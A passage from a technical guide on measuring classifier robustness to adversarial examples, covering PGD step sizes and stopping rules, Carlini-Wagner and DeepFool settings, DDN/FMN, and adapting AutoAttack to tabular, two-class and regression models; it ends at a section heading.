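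Stable results under restarts are weak evidence that a model's gradients are informative, though some papers rely on them. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) does so after finding that neither restarts nor an increase from 100 to 1,000 steps made much difference. The FAB paper also tested a CIFAR-10 model trained against L-infinity attacks, using L2 attacks at ε = 1.25. PGD left 34.6% robust accuracy after one run and 33.2% after 100, which looks like convergence, but Carlini-Wagner left 12.0% and FAB 11.2%. Robust accuracy under PGD had also barely fallen between ε = 1 and ε = 1.25, which was a warning sign.

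Restarts create a different problem if the model is random, for example because it adds noise to its inputs. Suppose such a model classifies a clean row correctly 99% of the time. Over 100 tries, it has a 63% chance of misclassifying that row at least once, even without an attack. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* warns about this effect. *ME-Net* (2019), a defence that randomly masks parts of an image, lost a few points of robust accuracy as restarts increased, and some of that loss may have been due to chance. To separate chance from the effect of the attack, an evaluator can run the model many times on both the final adversarial row and the clean row, and compare the error rates.

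### What carries over to other data

The reach condition and the case for normalising depend only on the shape of the ball and the form of the update, so they apply to any continuous input. Step sizes such as 0.01 or two brightness levels don't carry over, because they are specific to particular pixel scales and budgets. The ratio αT/ε can be computed for any study. The credit-scoring attacks in the first section used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.1, which gives an ample ratio of 4. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* uses PGD steps of 0.0005, which would need 400 iterations to cross a ball with ε = 0.1, the size of the paper's FGSM step.

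If each feature has its own budget, the step size needs to vary in proportion. With a single raw α of 0.01, a feature allowed to change by 0.5 in either direction would need 100 steps to cross its range, while a feature allowed to change by 0.005 would need one. Dividing each change by its feature's budget, as in the section on epsilon, solves this because α is then the same fraction of every budget.

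Rounding whole-number features after every step can stop an attack completely. If α is 0.3 of a credit card, for example, every change to an applicant's number of cards rounds back to the starting value. The attack can instead keep the unrounded value during the search, round a copy at each step, and check whether the model misclassifies the copy.

In long time series, an L-infinity sign step moves every time point by α, even where the gradient is close to zero and its sign may be numerical noise, whereas an L2 step hardly moves such points. A value of α that works for one norm is therefore no guide to the other, even after adjusting for the difference in step length.

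The step-size comparisons above all used images, so ε/10 or ε/4 may not suit a fraud model or a speech recogniser. Many tabular models are small enough that several hundred iterations per row may take very little compute. For these models, testing a range of settings is easier than choosing which image default to borrow.

### When to stop

Carlini and colleagues' advice to double the number of iterations, described in the first section, is a good core for a stopping rule, but it misses two of the faults described here. If α shrinks as T grows, the reach never increases. If α is too large, extra steps only repeat the same oscillation. In both cases, robust accuracy stays the same and the attack appears to have converged. The following procedure varies each setting separately, for each model and each ε:

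1. Run FGSM, then PGD with α = ε/10 for L-infinity or ε/4 for L2, and T = 50. Start one run from the clean input and one from a random point.
2. Double T with α fixed, and repeat until two doublings in a row break almost no further rows.
3. At that T, try other values of α, such as ε/2, ε/4, ε/10 and ε/25. Increase T for the smallest steps if αT is below 2ε.
4. Add restarts in batches, for example 5, then 10, then 20.
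5. If step 3 or 4 broke more than a few rows, return to step 2 with the best α.

A row counts as broken once any run has broken it. Further runs therefore can't raise robust accuracy, and they take less compute because they need to attack only the remaining rows. Each run should also check for success at every iteration, for the reason given in the previous section.

The gap between the models is the natural guide for putting a number on "almost no further rows". If two models are 3 points apart and the search is still gaining 1 point with each doubling, it hasn't settled which is more robust. A tolerance of 0.2 points, or two rows in a test set of 1,000, would be more convincing. With only 114 rows, one row is 0.9 points, so it makes sense to continue until a full round breaks no more rows.

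The number of broken rows is a better measure of convergence than the average loss. The average can level off while a few rows are still moving toward the decision boundary, and it can keep rising because of rows that the attack has already broken. If robust accuracy settles well above zero even at a very large ε, more PGD is unlikely to help, and the evaluator should try a different loss or kind of attack.

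## Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool: search constants, confidence and overshoot

Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool return a distance for each row instead of success or failure at one ε. If the search settings are poorly chosen, that distance is usually too large, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

### The Carlini-Wagner objective

The L2 attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

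‖δ‖₂² + c × max(m(x + δ), −κ)

Here m is the logit margin, the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. It is positive while the model is right and negative once it is wrong. The constant c weights the margin against the distance, and κ is the confidence, the margin by which the model must be wrong. (This is the untargeted form. Carlini and Wagner themselves aimed at a chosen wrong class.)

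Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions for the second term of the attack objective, which is weighted by c. The worst, cross-entropy, found adversarial examples three times as far from the original input as the best did. Its gradient averaged about one millionth near clean images and one half at the nearest adversarial example, so a c large enough to start the search moving is far too large by the end. The logit margin changes at a much steadier rate.

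To respect range limits, the attack optimises a new variable v in place of δ. For a feature with limits l and u, it sets

x + δ = l + (u − l) × (tanh(v) + 1)/2

The right-hand side stays between l and u whatever v is, so the attack never has to clip, but features near a limit move slowly. Carlini and Wagner use the Adam optimiser, whose early steps change each variable by roughly the learning rate, however small the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.01 and limits of 0 and 1, moving a feature from 0.5 to 0.6 takes about 20 steps, but moving it from 0.001 to 0.101 takes about 236. An exact zero would correspond to v = −∞, so Carlini and Wagner widen the range very slightly.

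Many table columns, such as missed payments or past bankruptcies, are zero for most people, so a short attack run may barely change them. Clipping after each step avoids this slowdown. With the logit-margin loss, Carlini and Wagner found almost the same distances whether or not they clipped after each step.

### Searching for c

A linear model shows what c does. If the weight vector is w, each small extension of δ lowers the margin term by c‖w‖₂ per unit of length, while the squared distance rises by 2‖δ‖₂ per unit. The two balance at ‖δ‖₂ = c‖w‖₂/2. The boundary lies at m/‖w‖₂, so the attack reaches it only if

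c ≥ 2m / ‖w‖₂²

For the 30-feature model in the previous section, with weights of 0.1 and a margin of 0.25, c must be at least 1.67.

Nobody knows this threshold in advance for a non-linear model, so the attack searches for it. A common version starts at c = 0.001, multiplies by ten after each failure, and bisects after the first success. For this applicant, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 fail, and 10 succeeds in the fifth round. Then 5.5, 3.25 and 2.125 succeed, and 1.5625 fails in the ninth round. An evaluator who allowed only four rounds would record the applicant as impossible to attack. An evaluator who ran nine rounds but used software that returned only the last result would do the same, so the attack must keep the smallest successful perturbation from any round.

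The threshold also depends on the feature scaling. If each feature's range spans four standard deviations, standardised values are spread four times as widely as min-max values. The weights are then four times smaller and the threshold is 16 times higher, at 26.7, so the first success comes in the sixth round. An attack limited to five rounds would break the model with min-max inputs but fail on the same model with standardised inputs.

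On the linear model, any c above the threshold leads to the same perturbation if the optimiser converges. On a neural network, a large c makes the early steps move toward the wrong class with little weight on distance, and the search may end with a larger perturbation than necessary. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST experiments, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. The smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best for 70% of inputs, and within 30% for 98%.

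One fixed c can't replace the search. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) found that the best c for individual MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained models often needed larger values. A search that stops at too small a c would therefore fail more often on those models and exaggerate their advantage in robustness.

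### Iterations, early stopping and learning rate

Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of 10,000 iterations, or 200,000 gradient evaluations per input. This was cautious, since Adam needed only 1,000 iterations to come within 5% of the best result 92% of the time. Rony and colleagues needed over 35 hours to attack 1,000 ImageNet photographs with Carlini-Wagner, so most evaluators run a shorter version.

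A shorter Carlini-Wagner search can be adequate for one model but far too weak for another. Pintor and colleagues used nine rounds of at most 250 iterations and chose the best of several settings for each image. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the median L2 distance was 0.67, close to the 0.61 they got with their own attack, FMN. On an adversarially trained MNIST model, it was 4.22, compared with 1.23 for FMN, so using Carlini-Wagner alone would have overstated that model's median distance more than threefold.

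Early stopping can shorten the search further without the evaluator noticing. Many implementations check the objective at intervals and end the round if it has barely fallen. A feature that moves slowly away from its limit can trigger this rule long before the row reaches the decision boundary. Evaluators can test for this by turning early stopping off for a pilot sample and checking whether the distances shrink.

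A learning rate of 0.01 suits features that run from 0 to 1. If an implementation optimises δ directly, each step can change income in the invented loan data from the section on epsilon by about $2,000 under min-max scaling, but only $400 under standardisation. A hundred steps can therefore cover the full $200,000 range with min-max scaling, but only $40,000 of it with standardisation.

With the tanh variable, the step is proportional to the width of the feature's range. If standardised revolving balance runs from −0.5 to 40 because of a few enormous debts, while standardised age runs from −2 to 2, then at a learning rate of 0.01 a standardised balance of 5 moves by about 0.095 standard deviations per step and a standardised age of 0 moves by 0.02. A learning rate small enough for balance is therefore too slow for age.

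Software that assumes limits of 0 and 1 is worse for standardised data, because it can't represent an age of −0.60 and so starts the search from a different applicant.

One remedy is to rescale every column to run from 0 to 1 for the attack's search, but compute ‖δ‖₂ in the threat model's units. Long-tailed columns may still need a logarithmic search variable. The evaluator can then try learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 on every model and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each row.

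### The L-infinity version

Replacing the L2 norm with L-infinity in the objective doesn't work, because the gradient of the L-infinity norm is zero for every feature except the one with the largest change. If two features have changed by almost the same amount, reducing one makes the other the largest, and the search alternates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ, using Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0). They start with τ = 1 and multiply it by 0.9 after each success.

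That starting value covers the whole range of a pixel, but only one standard deviation of a standardised feature. If the nearest error needs a change of 1.5, the change found in the first round exceeds τ and the search ends. Starting τ at the largest change the limits allow is safer. The results also aren't clearly better than those of simpler attacks. On CIFAR-10, for the easiest target class, the mean L-infinity distance was 0.0092, compared with 0.0078 for iterative sign steps.

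### Why kappa is in logit units

With a positive κ, the attack keeps pushing after the label has changed, until the wrong class leads by κ. On a linear model, the distance it needs is (m + κ)/‖w‖₂. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies both m and ‖w‖₂ by ten but leaves κ alone:

| Model | Margin m | ‖w‖₂ | Distance at κ = 0 | Distance at κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
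| Logits multiplied by ten | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.625 |

The two models are equally robust, but at κ = 5 the original looks almost three times as robust as the copy.

Real models differ this much too. Carlini and Wagner studied defensive distillation, a training method that produces very large logits. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one, so a κ of 5 is demanding for the ordinary network but trivial for the distilled one.

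κ should therefore be 0 when measuring distance, as Pintor and colleagues also specify. If a published result used a positive κ, the only reliable correction is to rerun the attack at 0, because dividing by a typical logit size would fix the scale but not remove the extra distance.

A positive κ is justified when the attacker must build examples on one model and use them on another. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the data. As κ rose from 0 to 20, the share of examples that also fooled the second model rose steadily to close to 100%. Reaching that level took κ = 40 when the second model was distilled. To compare several target models this way, an evaluator should build one set of examples on one source model, so that every target faces the same inputs.

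A positive κ can also be justified when the attacker needs a confident wrong answer. If a lender approves automatically only when a two-class model gives at least a 90% probability of repayment, the attack needs a margin of ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, in favour of repayment. κ is then part of the threat model, and the same value is right for every two-class model under that rule because the lender acts on each model's output probability.

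### How DeepFool reaches the boundary

DeepFool has no c and no learning rate. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, repeat a step based on the exact linear answer from the section on matching budgets:

1. For each wrong class k, compute the logit gap fₖ = Zₖ − Z_y and its gradient wₖ, where y is the class the model originally predicted.
2. Estimate the distance to each class's boundary, |fₖ|/‖wₖ‖₂ for L2 or |fₖ|/‖wₖ‖₁ for L-infinity, and pick the nearest.
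3. Take the step that would land exactly on that boundary if the model were linear.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise repeat from the new point.

The two steps are:

- L2 step = |fₖ| × wₖ / ‖wₖ‖₂²
- L-infinity step = |fₖ| × sign(wₖ) / ‖wₖ‖₁

For a gap of −1 with gradient (3, −4), the L2 step is (0.12, −0.16), with length 0.2. The L-infinity step is (0.143, −0.143).

DeepFool implementations usually expose three settings. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the number of classes to test, the maximum number of iterations, and the overshoot (explained below), which it describes as a termination criterion to prevent vanishing updates. Testing fewer classes saves gradient evaluations but can miss the nearest boundary. For tabular data, the evaluator also has to add range limits, which the published algorithm lacks. As with L2 PGD,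 the evaluator should set the entries of wₖ for features that can't change to zero before the division.

### Overshoot, and how to remove it

On a linear model, DeepFool's step ends exactly on the boundary, where the two classes tie. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the finished perturbation by 1 + η, with an overshoot η of 0.02. In the example above, the L2 perturbation becomes (0.1224, −0.1632), and its length rises from 0.2 to 0.204. At ε = 0.202, an evaluation based on the longer length would count this row as robust, although a misclassified input lies within the budget.

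If every model is attacked with the same overshoot, the 2% rarely changes their ranking. It matters more when one model's distances come from DeepFool and another's from Carlini-Wagner, or when someone has raised η to make a failing attack succeed. At η = 0.5, the same row would have a reported distance of 0.3.

A binary search along the line between x and x + δ removes the excess. The model is right at x and wrong at x + δ, so the evaluator tests the midpoint, keeps the half with one correctly classified end and one misclassified end, and repeats. Ten halvings take ten forward passes and no gradients, and they narrow the interval to 0.204/1,024, about 0.0002, so the reported distance falls to between 0.2000 and 0.2002. The evaluator must return the misclassified end of the final interval. The same search can shorten the perturbation found by any attack, including a Carlini-Wagner attack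 run with a positive κ.

For features that take only certain values, the last step is to round and check the label again, because rounding can easily move a point this close to the boundary back across it. A 16-bit audio file, for example, stores samples in steps of about 0.00003. If DeepFool changes a sample by 0.0005, the 2% overshoot adds only 0.00001, which rounding can erase. Carlini and Wagner had the same problem with whole-number pixels. When rounding undid an attack, they changed one pixel value at a time until it worked again, and this never failed on their images. A similar search over whole-number features may work for tabular data, though it has fewer values to try when a feature has only three or four.

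### Why DeepFool usually stops too far away

DeepFool stops as soon as the predicted label changes, as *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes. It reaches some point on the boundary but does not search for the nearest one. At the nearest point, δ is perpendicular to the boundary unless a range limit constrains it. *SuperDeepFool* (2023) notes that DeepFool's convergence result guarantees a point on the boundary but does not guarantee that δ is perpendicular to the boundary there.

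DeepFool can overestimate the distance to the decision boundary when features interact. For example, if a model's score is 1 − a − ab, where a and b are changes to two features, the gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so DeepFool changes only a. It reaches a score of exactly 0 at a = 1 and stops there, at a distance of 1 before overshoot. The gradient at that point is (−1, −1), so b now affects the score as much as a does. The nearest point on the decision boundary is at about a = 0.72 and b = 0.38, a distance of 0.82. DeepFool's distance is 22% too large, and a line search doesn't help, because every point on the straight path back to the input is classified correctly.

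*SuperDeepFool* adds a projection step that turns the perturbation toward the perpendicular. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also acknowledge that their greedy method may miss the minimum, though they considered its results good approximations. The results from Carlini and Wagner are less encouraging:

| Dataset | Mean L2 distance, DeepFool | Mean L2 distance, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 |
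| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 |

The excess varies from 55% to 400%, so no standard correction factor would work. DeepFool is useful for a quick first estimate, but a ranking of models shouldn't rest on it alone.

### Models with one output

Fraud and credit models often return a single probability, while most attack software expects one logit per class. If the software takes the argmax of a single output, it assigns every row the same class, so the label never changes and the model appears perfectly robust.

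The evaluator should take the single logit z, before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability, and give the software the pair (0, z), so that the gap between the two is z. The pair (−z, z) gives the same labels and DeepFool steps but doubles the gap, so κ = 5 has only the effect that κ = 2.5 would have with (0, z). If the lender rejects applicants above a default probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the boundary is at z = ln(0.2/0.8), about −1.39, and the pair should be (0, z + 1.39).

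Giving DeepFool the probability itself is a more serious mistake. Suppose a linear model has z = 6, so the probability is 0.9975. The correct distance is 6/‖w‖₂. The probability curve is almost flat there, with a slope of 0.00247, so DeepFool estimates a distance of (0.9975 − 0.5)/(0.00247 × ‖w‖₂), or about 202/‖w‖₂. The resulting step is 34 times too long, but it changes the label, so DeepFool reports success. Carlini and Wagner found that DeepFool failed altogether on the distilled networks, where the probabilities' gradients were almost always zero.

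### From distances to a robustness curve

To draw a curve, the evaluator needs one distance d for each row. It is 0 if the model was already wrong, the norm of δ if the attack succeeded, and infinite if the attack failed. The software may not set d to 0 for rows the model already misclassified. DeepFool moves a row until the predicted label changes, so it may correct the mistake on a misclassified row, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out.

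The attack succeeds on a row at ε if d ≤ ε, and robust accuracy at ε is the share of rows with d > ε. Suppose ten applicants have distances of 0, 0, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and infinity. At ε = 0.1, robust accuracy is 50%. The attack success rate is also 50%, or 37.5% if we exclude the two applicants the model misclassified before the attack. Dropping the applicant with infinite distance, for whom the attack failed, would lower robust accuracy to 44% and make the attack look stronger than it was.

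Averaging distances over successful attacks alone can mislead in the same way. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of losses on the hardest target classes, a probability-based loss had a mean distance of 2.93, against 6.03 for the logit margin. But the probability-based loss succeeded on only 18% of images, presumably the easy ones, while the logit margin succeeded on all of them. The median avoids this problem if failures are counted as infinite distances, as Pintor and colleagues count them, because it stays finite as long as the attack breaks at least half of the rows.

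A minimum-norm attack's success rate is not very informative unless it is reported at a specific ε. In tests by Cinà and colleagues, one version of DeepFool fooled a gradient-masking model on every image, but its perturbations were so large that it scored below 1 on a scale where 100 means matching the shortest known distances.

Some evaluators shrink or clip a finished minimum-norm example to the ε ball and test the model again. If the example has an L2 distance of 0.20 and ε is 0.15, shrinking it moves it back from the boundary to the side where the model is usually right. A correct answer there gives no information about the rest of the ball, because the attack was not set up to search within that ε. At best, the retest confirms that the attack found no adversarial example within ε, which the distance of 0.20 already showed.

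Clipping an L2 example to an L-infinity ball is more harmful. Consider a linear model with weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1 and a margin of 0.9. The smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the decision boundary changes the features by 0.225, 0.075, 0.075 and 0.075. Clipping it to an L-infinity ε of 0.16 reduces the first change to 0.16, so the margin falls by only 0.705 and the prediction stays the same. An attack designed for L-infinity would change all four features by 0.16 and lower the margin by 0.96, enough to change the prediction. The clipped example's failure therefore doesn't show that the model is robust at this ε, which should be tested with an attack designed for L-infinity.

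### DDN and FMN

Two newer attacks avoid the search over c. One is Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), by Rony and colleagues, which rescales the perturbation δ to a current length after each gradient step. That length is multiplied by 1 − γ if the latest example fooled the model and by 1 + γ otherwise. The attack therefore keeps crossing the decision boundary, and it returns the shortest perturbation that fooled the model. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DDN took under ten minutes and found shorter perturbations than Carlini-Wagner found in 35 hours.

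DDN works only in L2 and needs a starting length, a step size, a number of iterations and γ. Its starting length of 1 is in pixel units. With γ = 0.05, reaching a distance of 0.01 from there takes 90 iterations, so a 100-iteration run has only 10 left to refine the result. The median distance from a DeepFool pilot run is a better starting length.

FMN, the Fast Minimum-Norm attack by Pintor and colleagues, extends the idea to L-infinity and other norms. It uses the logit margin instead of cross-entropy, estimates the starting length, and gradually reduces both γ and the step size to dampen the oscillation. It can also start from an input of another class, which helps if the gradient near the original is uninformative. For tabular data, that starting row should have the same values as the original for any features that can't be changed.

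FMN and DDN seem to suffer less from imperfect settings than Carlini-Wagner. Pintor and colleagues measured the median L2 distance on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model twice, first with the best settings for each image and then with the same settings for every image. The median rose from 0.67 to 0.86 for Carlini-Wagner, from 0.61 to 0.67 for FMN, and from 0.64 to 0.66 for DDN. Neither newer attack always finds the shorter distance. On one MNIST model with certified training, DDN found a median of 0.79 and FMN 0.94, so it makes sense to run both in L2 and keep the shorter distance for each row.

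FMN's step sizes for images don't suit tables with few features. The original version divides the gradient by its L2 norm even when it measures distance in L-infinity, and Pintor and colleagues tried initial steps of 10, 100 and 1,000 for L-infinity. A step of 10 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by 0.18, but spread over 30 features it changes each by 1.8, which is more than the full range of a min-max scaled feature.

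### Tuning FMN automatically

In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) chose these settings by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. They made FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable, which gave 12 configurations. For each, they ran 32 trials, eight spread over the search space and 24 chosen by the model, and kept the settings with the smallest median distance. For L-infinity, they also replaced the L2-normalised step with a sign step, so the step size is the change per feature.

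One configuration took about 263 seconds to tune on a single GPU, so all 12 would take under an hour. On 1,000 separate test images per dataset, the tuned attack left lower robust accuracy than the better of two APGD versions on seven of nine CIFAR-10 models and all three ImageNet models. The most successful loss was one from AutoAttack that divides the margin by a difference between logits, so that multiplying the logits by ten has no effect. (The next section covers its trouble with two-class models.)

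All of these tests used L-infinity and images, so the tuning method should carry over to other data better than the specific settings it found. Several of the best step sizes were exactly 8/255, the smallest value the search allowed, which suggests that smaller steps might have done better. Anyone tuning FMN on other data should set the search range in that data's units and widen it if the best value is at either end.

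The median may also be the wrong target. It depends only on the middle row, so a setting can improve it while getting worse on rows near the ε of interest. If the main result is robust accuracy at ε = 0.05, and about 90% of rows survive there, it would be better to tune for the number of rows broken at 0.05. The tuning rows should be separate from the test rows, and every model should get the same number of trials.

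## AutoAttack outside image classification

AutoAttack needs far less tuning than the attacks in the last two sections, but its standard version is designed for images. It requires values between 0 and 1, features arranged in a grid, and at least ten classes, so that it can target nine wrong ones separately. A fraud model with standardised tabular inputs and two classes meets none of these conditions.

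### The four parts

Croce and Hein use the same settings for every model:

| Part | Type | Budget per row |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy loss | Fixed-budget | One run of 100 iterations |
| APGD with targeted DLR loss | Fixed-budget | 100 iterations for each of nine wrong classes |
| Targeted FAB | Minimum-norm | 100 iterations for each of nine wrong classes |
| Square Attack | Fixed-budget, no gradients | 5,000 forward passes |

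The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original input. Like DeepFool, FAB steps toward a linear estimate of the decision boundary, but it also pulls each new point back toward the original input to keep the perturbation small. A row counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

Using several different attacks protects against the failure of any one of them. On one CIFAR-10 model with 81.3% clean accuracy, APGD with cross-entropy left 79.7% robust accuracy, which made the defence seem excellent. APGD with the DLR loss left 41.2%, FAB 40.7% and Square Attack 48.0%. Across 49 image models, APGD with the DLR loss was the most reliable of the four, never more than 12 points behind the best attack. The largest gap was 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB.

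### How APGD sets its step size

APGD (Auto-PGD) is PGD with a step size that depends on progress:

1. Take a first step of size 2ε, using the gradient's sign under L-infinity or the normalised gradient under L2, and project back into the ball.
2. At each later iteration, work out where an ordinary PGD step would land. Move 75% of the way there, add 25% of the previous move (the momentum), and project again.
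3. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there.
5. After halving, return to the best point and continue from it.

For 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The first 22 steps have size 2ε, and at least 17 of them must raise the loss or the step size is halved. If every checkpoint halves the step size, it is ε/64 after iteration 93. The long first phase explores the whole ball, and the later phases refine the best point found. Since the first step alone can cross the ball, APGD always meets the reach condition for PGD.

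Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 image models trained for L-infinity robustness. With the same number of iterations, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy loss and on 35 with DLR. On most of the others, steps of 2ε worked best throughout. They attribute this to gradient masking, since PGD with such large steps behaves more like a random search.

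### What "parameter-free" leaves open

The name covers only the step size and the other internal settings. The evaluator still chooses the norm, ε, the valid ranges and the features that can change, which are all threat-model settings. Anyone running APGD on its own also chooses the loss and the number of iterations.

Researchers can make these choices without noticing when they use software defaults. Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, runs APGD by default for 10 iterations with cross-entropy loss and an ε of 8/255. AutoAttack runs the same algorithm for 100 iterations with cross-entropy and 900 with DLR, so two papers can both report "APGD" after very different searches. By the published formula, a 10-iteration run has its first checkpoint after three steps, and the step size is halved if fewer than 75% of them succeeded, so one unsuccessful step is enough. In the previous results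 on vision encoders, two models ranked in opposite orders under 10 and 100 APGD iterations, which is a good reason to state the number of iterations.

### Inputs that don't run from 0 to 1

AutoAttack's official code clips every perturbed value to between 0 and 1, but standardised features often fall outside that range. In the invented loan data from the section on epsilon, the 35-year-old who earns $50,000 has standardised values of −0.60 and −0.25. Clipping raises both to 0, the values for the average applicant, a 44-year-old who earns $60,000. This is a much larger change than an ε of 0.1 allows. If the model classifies the average applicant differently, the software reports a successful attack even though clipping alone changed the prediction. The problem is worse for audio, because a waveform usually runs from −1 to 1 and clipping sets all its negative values to 0.

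Computing the norm of the difference between each returned row and the original exposes this fault immediately.

Some software takes the valid range as an argument, including the version in HEART's *How to Simulate AutoAttack*, a guide to a model-testing library. Otherwise, the evaluator can put a conversion layer in front of the model and let the attack work on inputs between 0 and 1. The conversion must preserve the budgets. Suppose income may change by $5,000 and runs from $10,000 to $210,000, while age may change by two years and runs from 20 to 80. Income's range is 40 budgets wide and age's is 30. Using the wider one for both gives:

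- income = 10,000 + 200,000v₁
- age = 20 + 80v₂, capped at 80

An L-infinity ε of 1/40 on v₁ and v₂ then allows changes of up to $5,000 and two years of age. Converting age with its own range, as 20 + 60v₂, would have limited the age change to 1.5 years.

Features that the attacker cannot change should be left out of the attack's input, because random starts and Square Attack change features regardless of their gradients. The conversion layer can add the fixed values back before passing the row to the model. AutoAttack drops rows from the batch once it has successfully attacked them, so the layer must track which fixed values belong to which row. Attacking one row at a time avoids this tracking but is slow.

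### The DLR loss and the number of classes

The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the logit margin by another gap between logits:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 5, 2 and 1 and the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or −0.75. This scale-independent loss worked best in the FMN tuning experiments.

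A two-class model has no third logit, and the official code has stopped with an unhelpful indexing error on such data. Its maintainers added automatic checks for unsuitable cases in 2021. Replacing z₃ with z₂ would prevent the crash, but the loss would then equal −1 for every input the model classifies correctly. For example, logits of 5 and 2 would give −(5 − 2)/(5 − 2) = −1. The gradient would be zero on those inputs, so the attack would fail and the model would look perfectly robust.

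The targeted version needs four classes because it divides the gap between the correct and target logits by z₁ minus the average of z₃ and z₄, as in the Torchattacks code. With only three classes, an evaluator might try the untargeted denominator, but the loss would again be stuck at −1 whenever the target has the lowest logit.

The plain logit margin can replace the DLR loss for any number of classes. With three classes, the evaluator can run it once against each wrong class. On the image models, APGD left an average robust accuracy of 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. On individual models, however, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse.

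For two classes, running APGD with both cross-entropy and the margin adds almost nothing to the ensemble. If m is the margin, two-class cross-entropy is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient is the margin's gradient multiplied by −1/(1 + eᵐ). Maximising cross-entropy and minimising m therefore push the input in the same direction. APGD ignores the gradient's length, and every step that raises cross-entropy lowers m, so both versions halve the step size at the same checkpoints. From the same starting point, they follow the same path unless the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, in which case only the margin version works.

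AutoAttack is therefore much weaker on a two-class model than the standard ensemble is on CIFAR-10, where it makes ten APGD runs and nine FAB runs per image. With two classes there is only one target, so only one distinct APGD run and one FAB run remain. Running APGD with the margin loss from ten random starts and FAB from nine restores the original number of gradient iterations, but not the variety that nine targets provide. The default number of classes for FAB in Torchattacks is ten, so the evaluator also has to change that setting.

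This section applies to models with a single output z only after that output is converted to the pair of logits (0, z), as described in the previous section.

### Regression

A regression model has no classes, so cross-entropy, DLR and robust accuracy are undefined. APGD's step-size rule still works, because it needs only a number to maximise. The simplest option is to maximise the prediction error within ε and compare the models' average errors under attack.

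To get a robustness curve, the evaluator must decide how large an error counts as a failure. Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand of 500 megawatts, the true figure is 510, and the grid operator can cope with an error of 30. The attack succeeds if it pushes the forecast below 480 or above 540. An attack that maximises squared error would start by lowering the forecast, because it is already too low, and might never test whether raising it would succeed. Two runs, one to lower the forecast and one to raise it, cover both directions. Using two runs also helps if the evaluator measures error from the model's clean forecast, because the squared error then has zero gradient at the clean input.

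FAB works with the same thresholds. The logit pair is (0, f − 540) for the upper threshold and (0, 480 − f) for the lower one, where f is the forecast. Robust accuracy is then the share of rows whose forecast stays within the tolerance, which must be the same for every model.

### Square Attack without a grid

Square Attack repeatedly picks a square patch of the image, changes it, and keeps the change if the model does worse. The patches start large and shrink during the search. Nearby pixels usually belong to the same object, so changing them together is a sensible way to search an image. In a table, age may sit next to income only because someone entered the columns in that order. Reordering the columns would change the attack's results without changing the model.

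The code also requires inputs with channel, height and width dimensions. Passing 30 features as a one-pixel image with 30 colour channels meets this requirement, but every proposal then redraws the direction of all 30 changes, so the search can never refine a promising row by altering only a few features.

For tabular data under L-infinity, a better version of Square Attack picks a random subset of the changeable features, moves each one to +ε or −ε from its original value, and keeps the result if the margin falls. It can start with 80% of the features, as Square Attack does, and reduce that share over the run. If no more than 12 features can change, there are at most 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of +ε and −ε, so the evaluator can test them all in fewer than the standard 5,000 forward passes. In time series and audio, neighbouring samples are related, so the natural patch is a short window of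 consecutive time steps.

Square Attack is worth keeping for non-image models, even though it was designed for images. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model whose output jumps as the input changes, which makes gradients a poor guide. FAB broke no images, and the better APGD version reduced robust accuracy to 32.3%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, Square Attack reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Tabular pipelines often contain similar jumps, for example when they group ages into bands or round amounts before passing them to the model.

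*Less is More?*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, describes how much each component of AutoAttack contributes as insufficiently explored, even for its standard use. An evaluator who has to leave out a component should say so and not call the remaining attacks AutoAttack.

### Rules that link features

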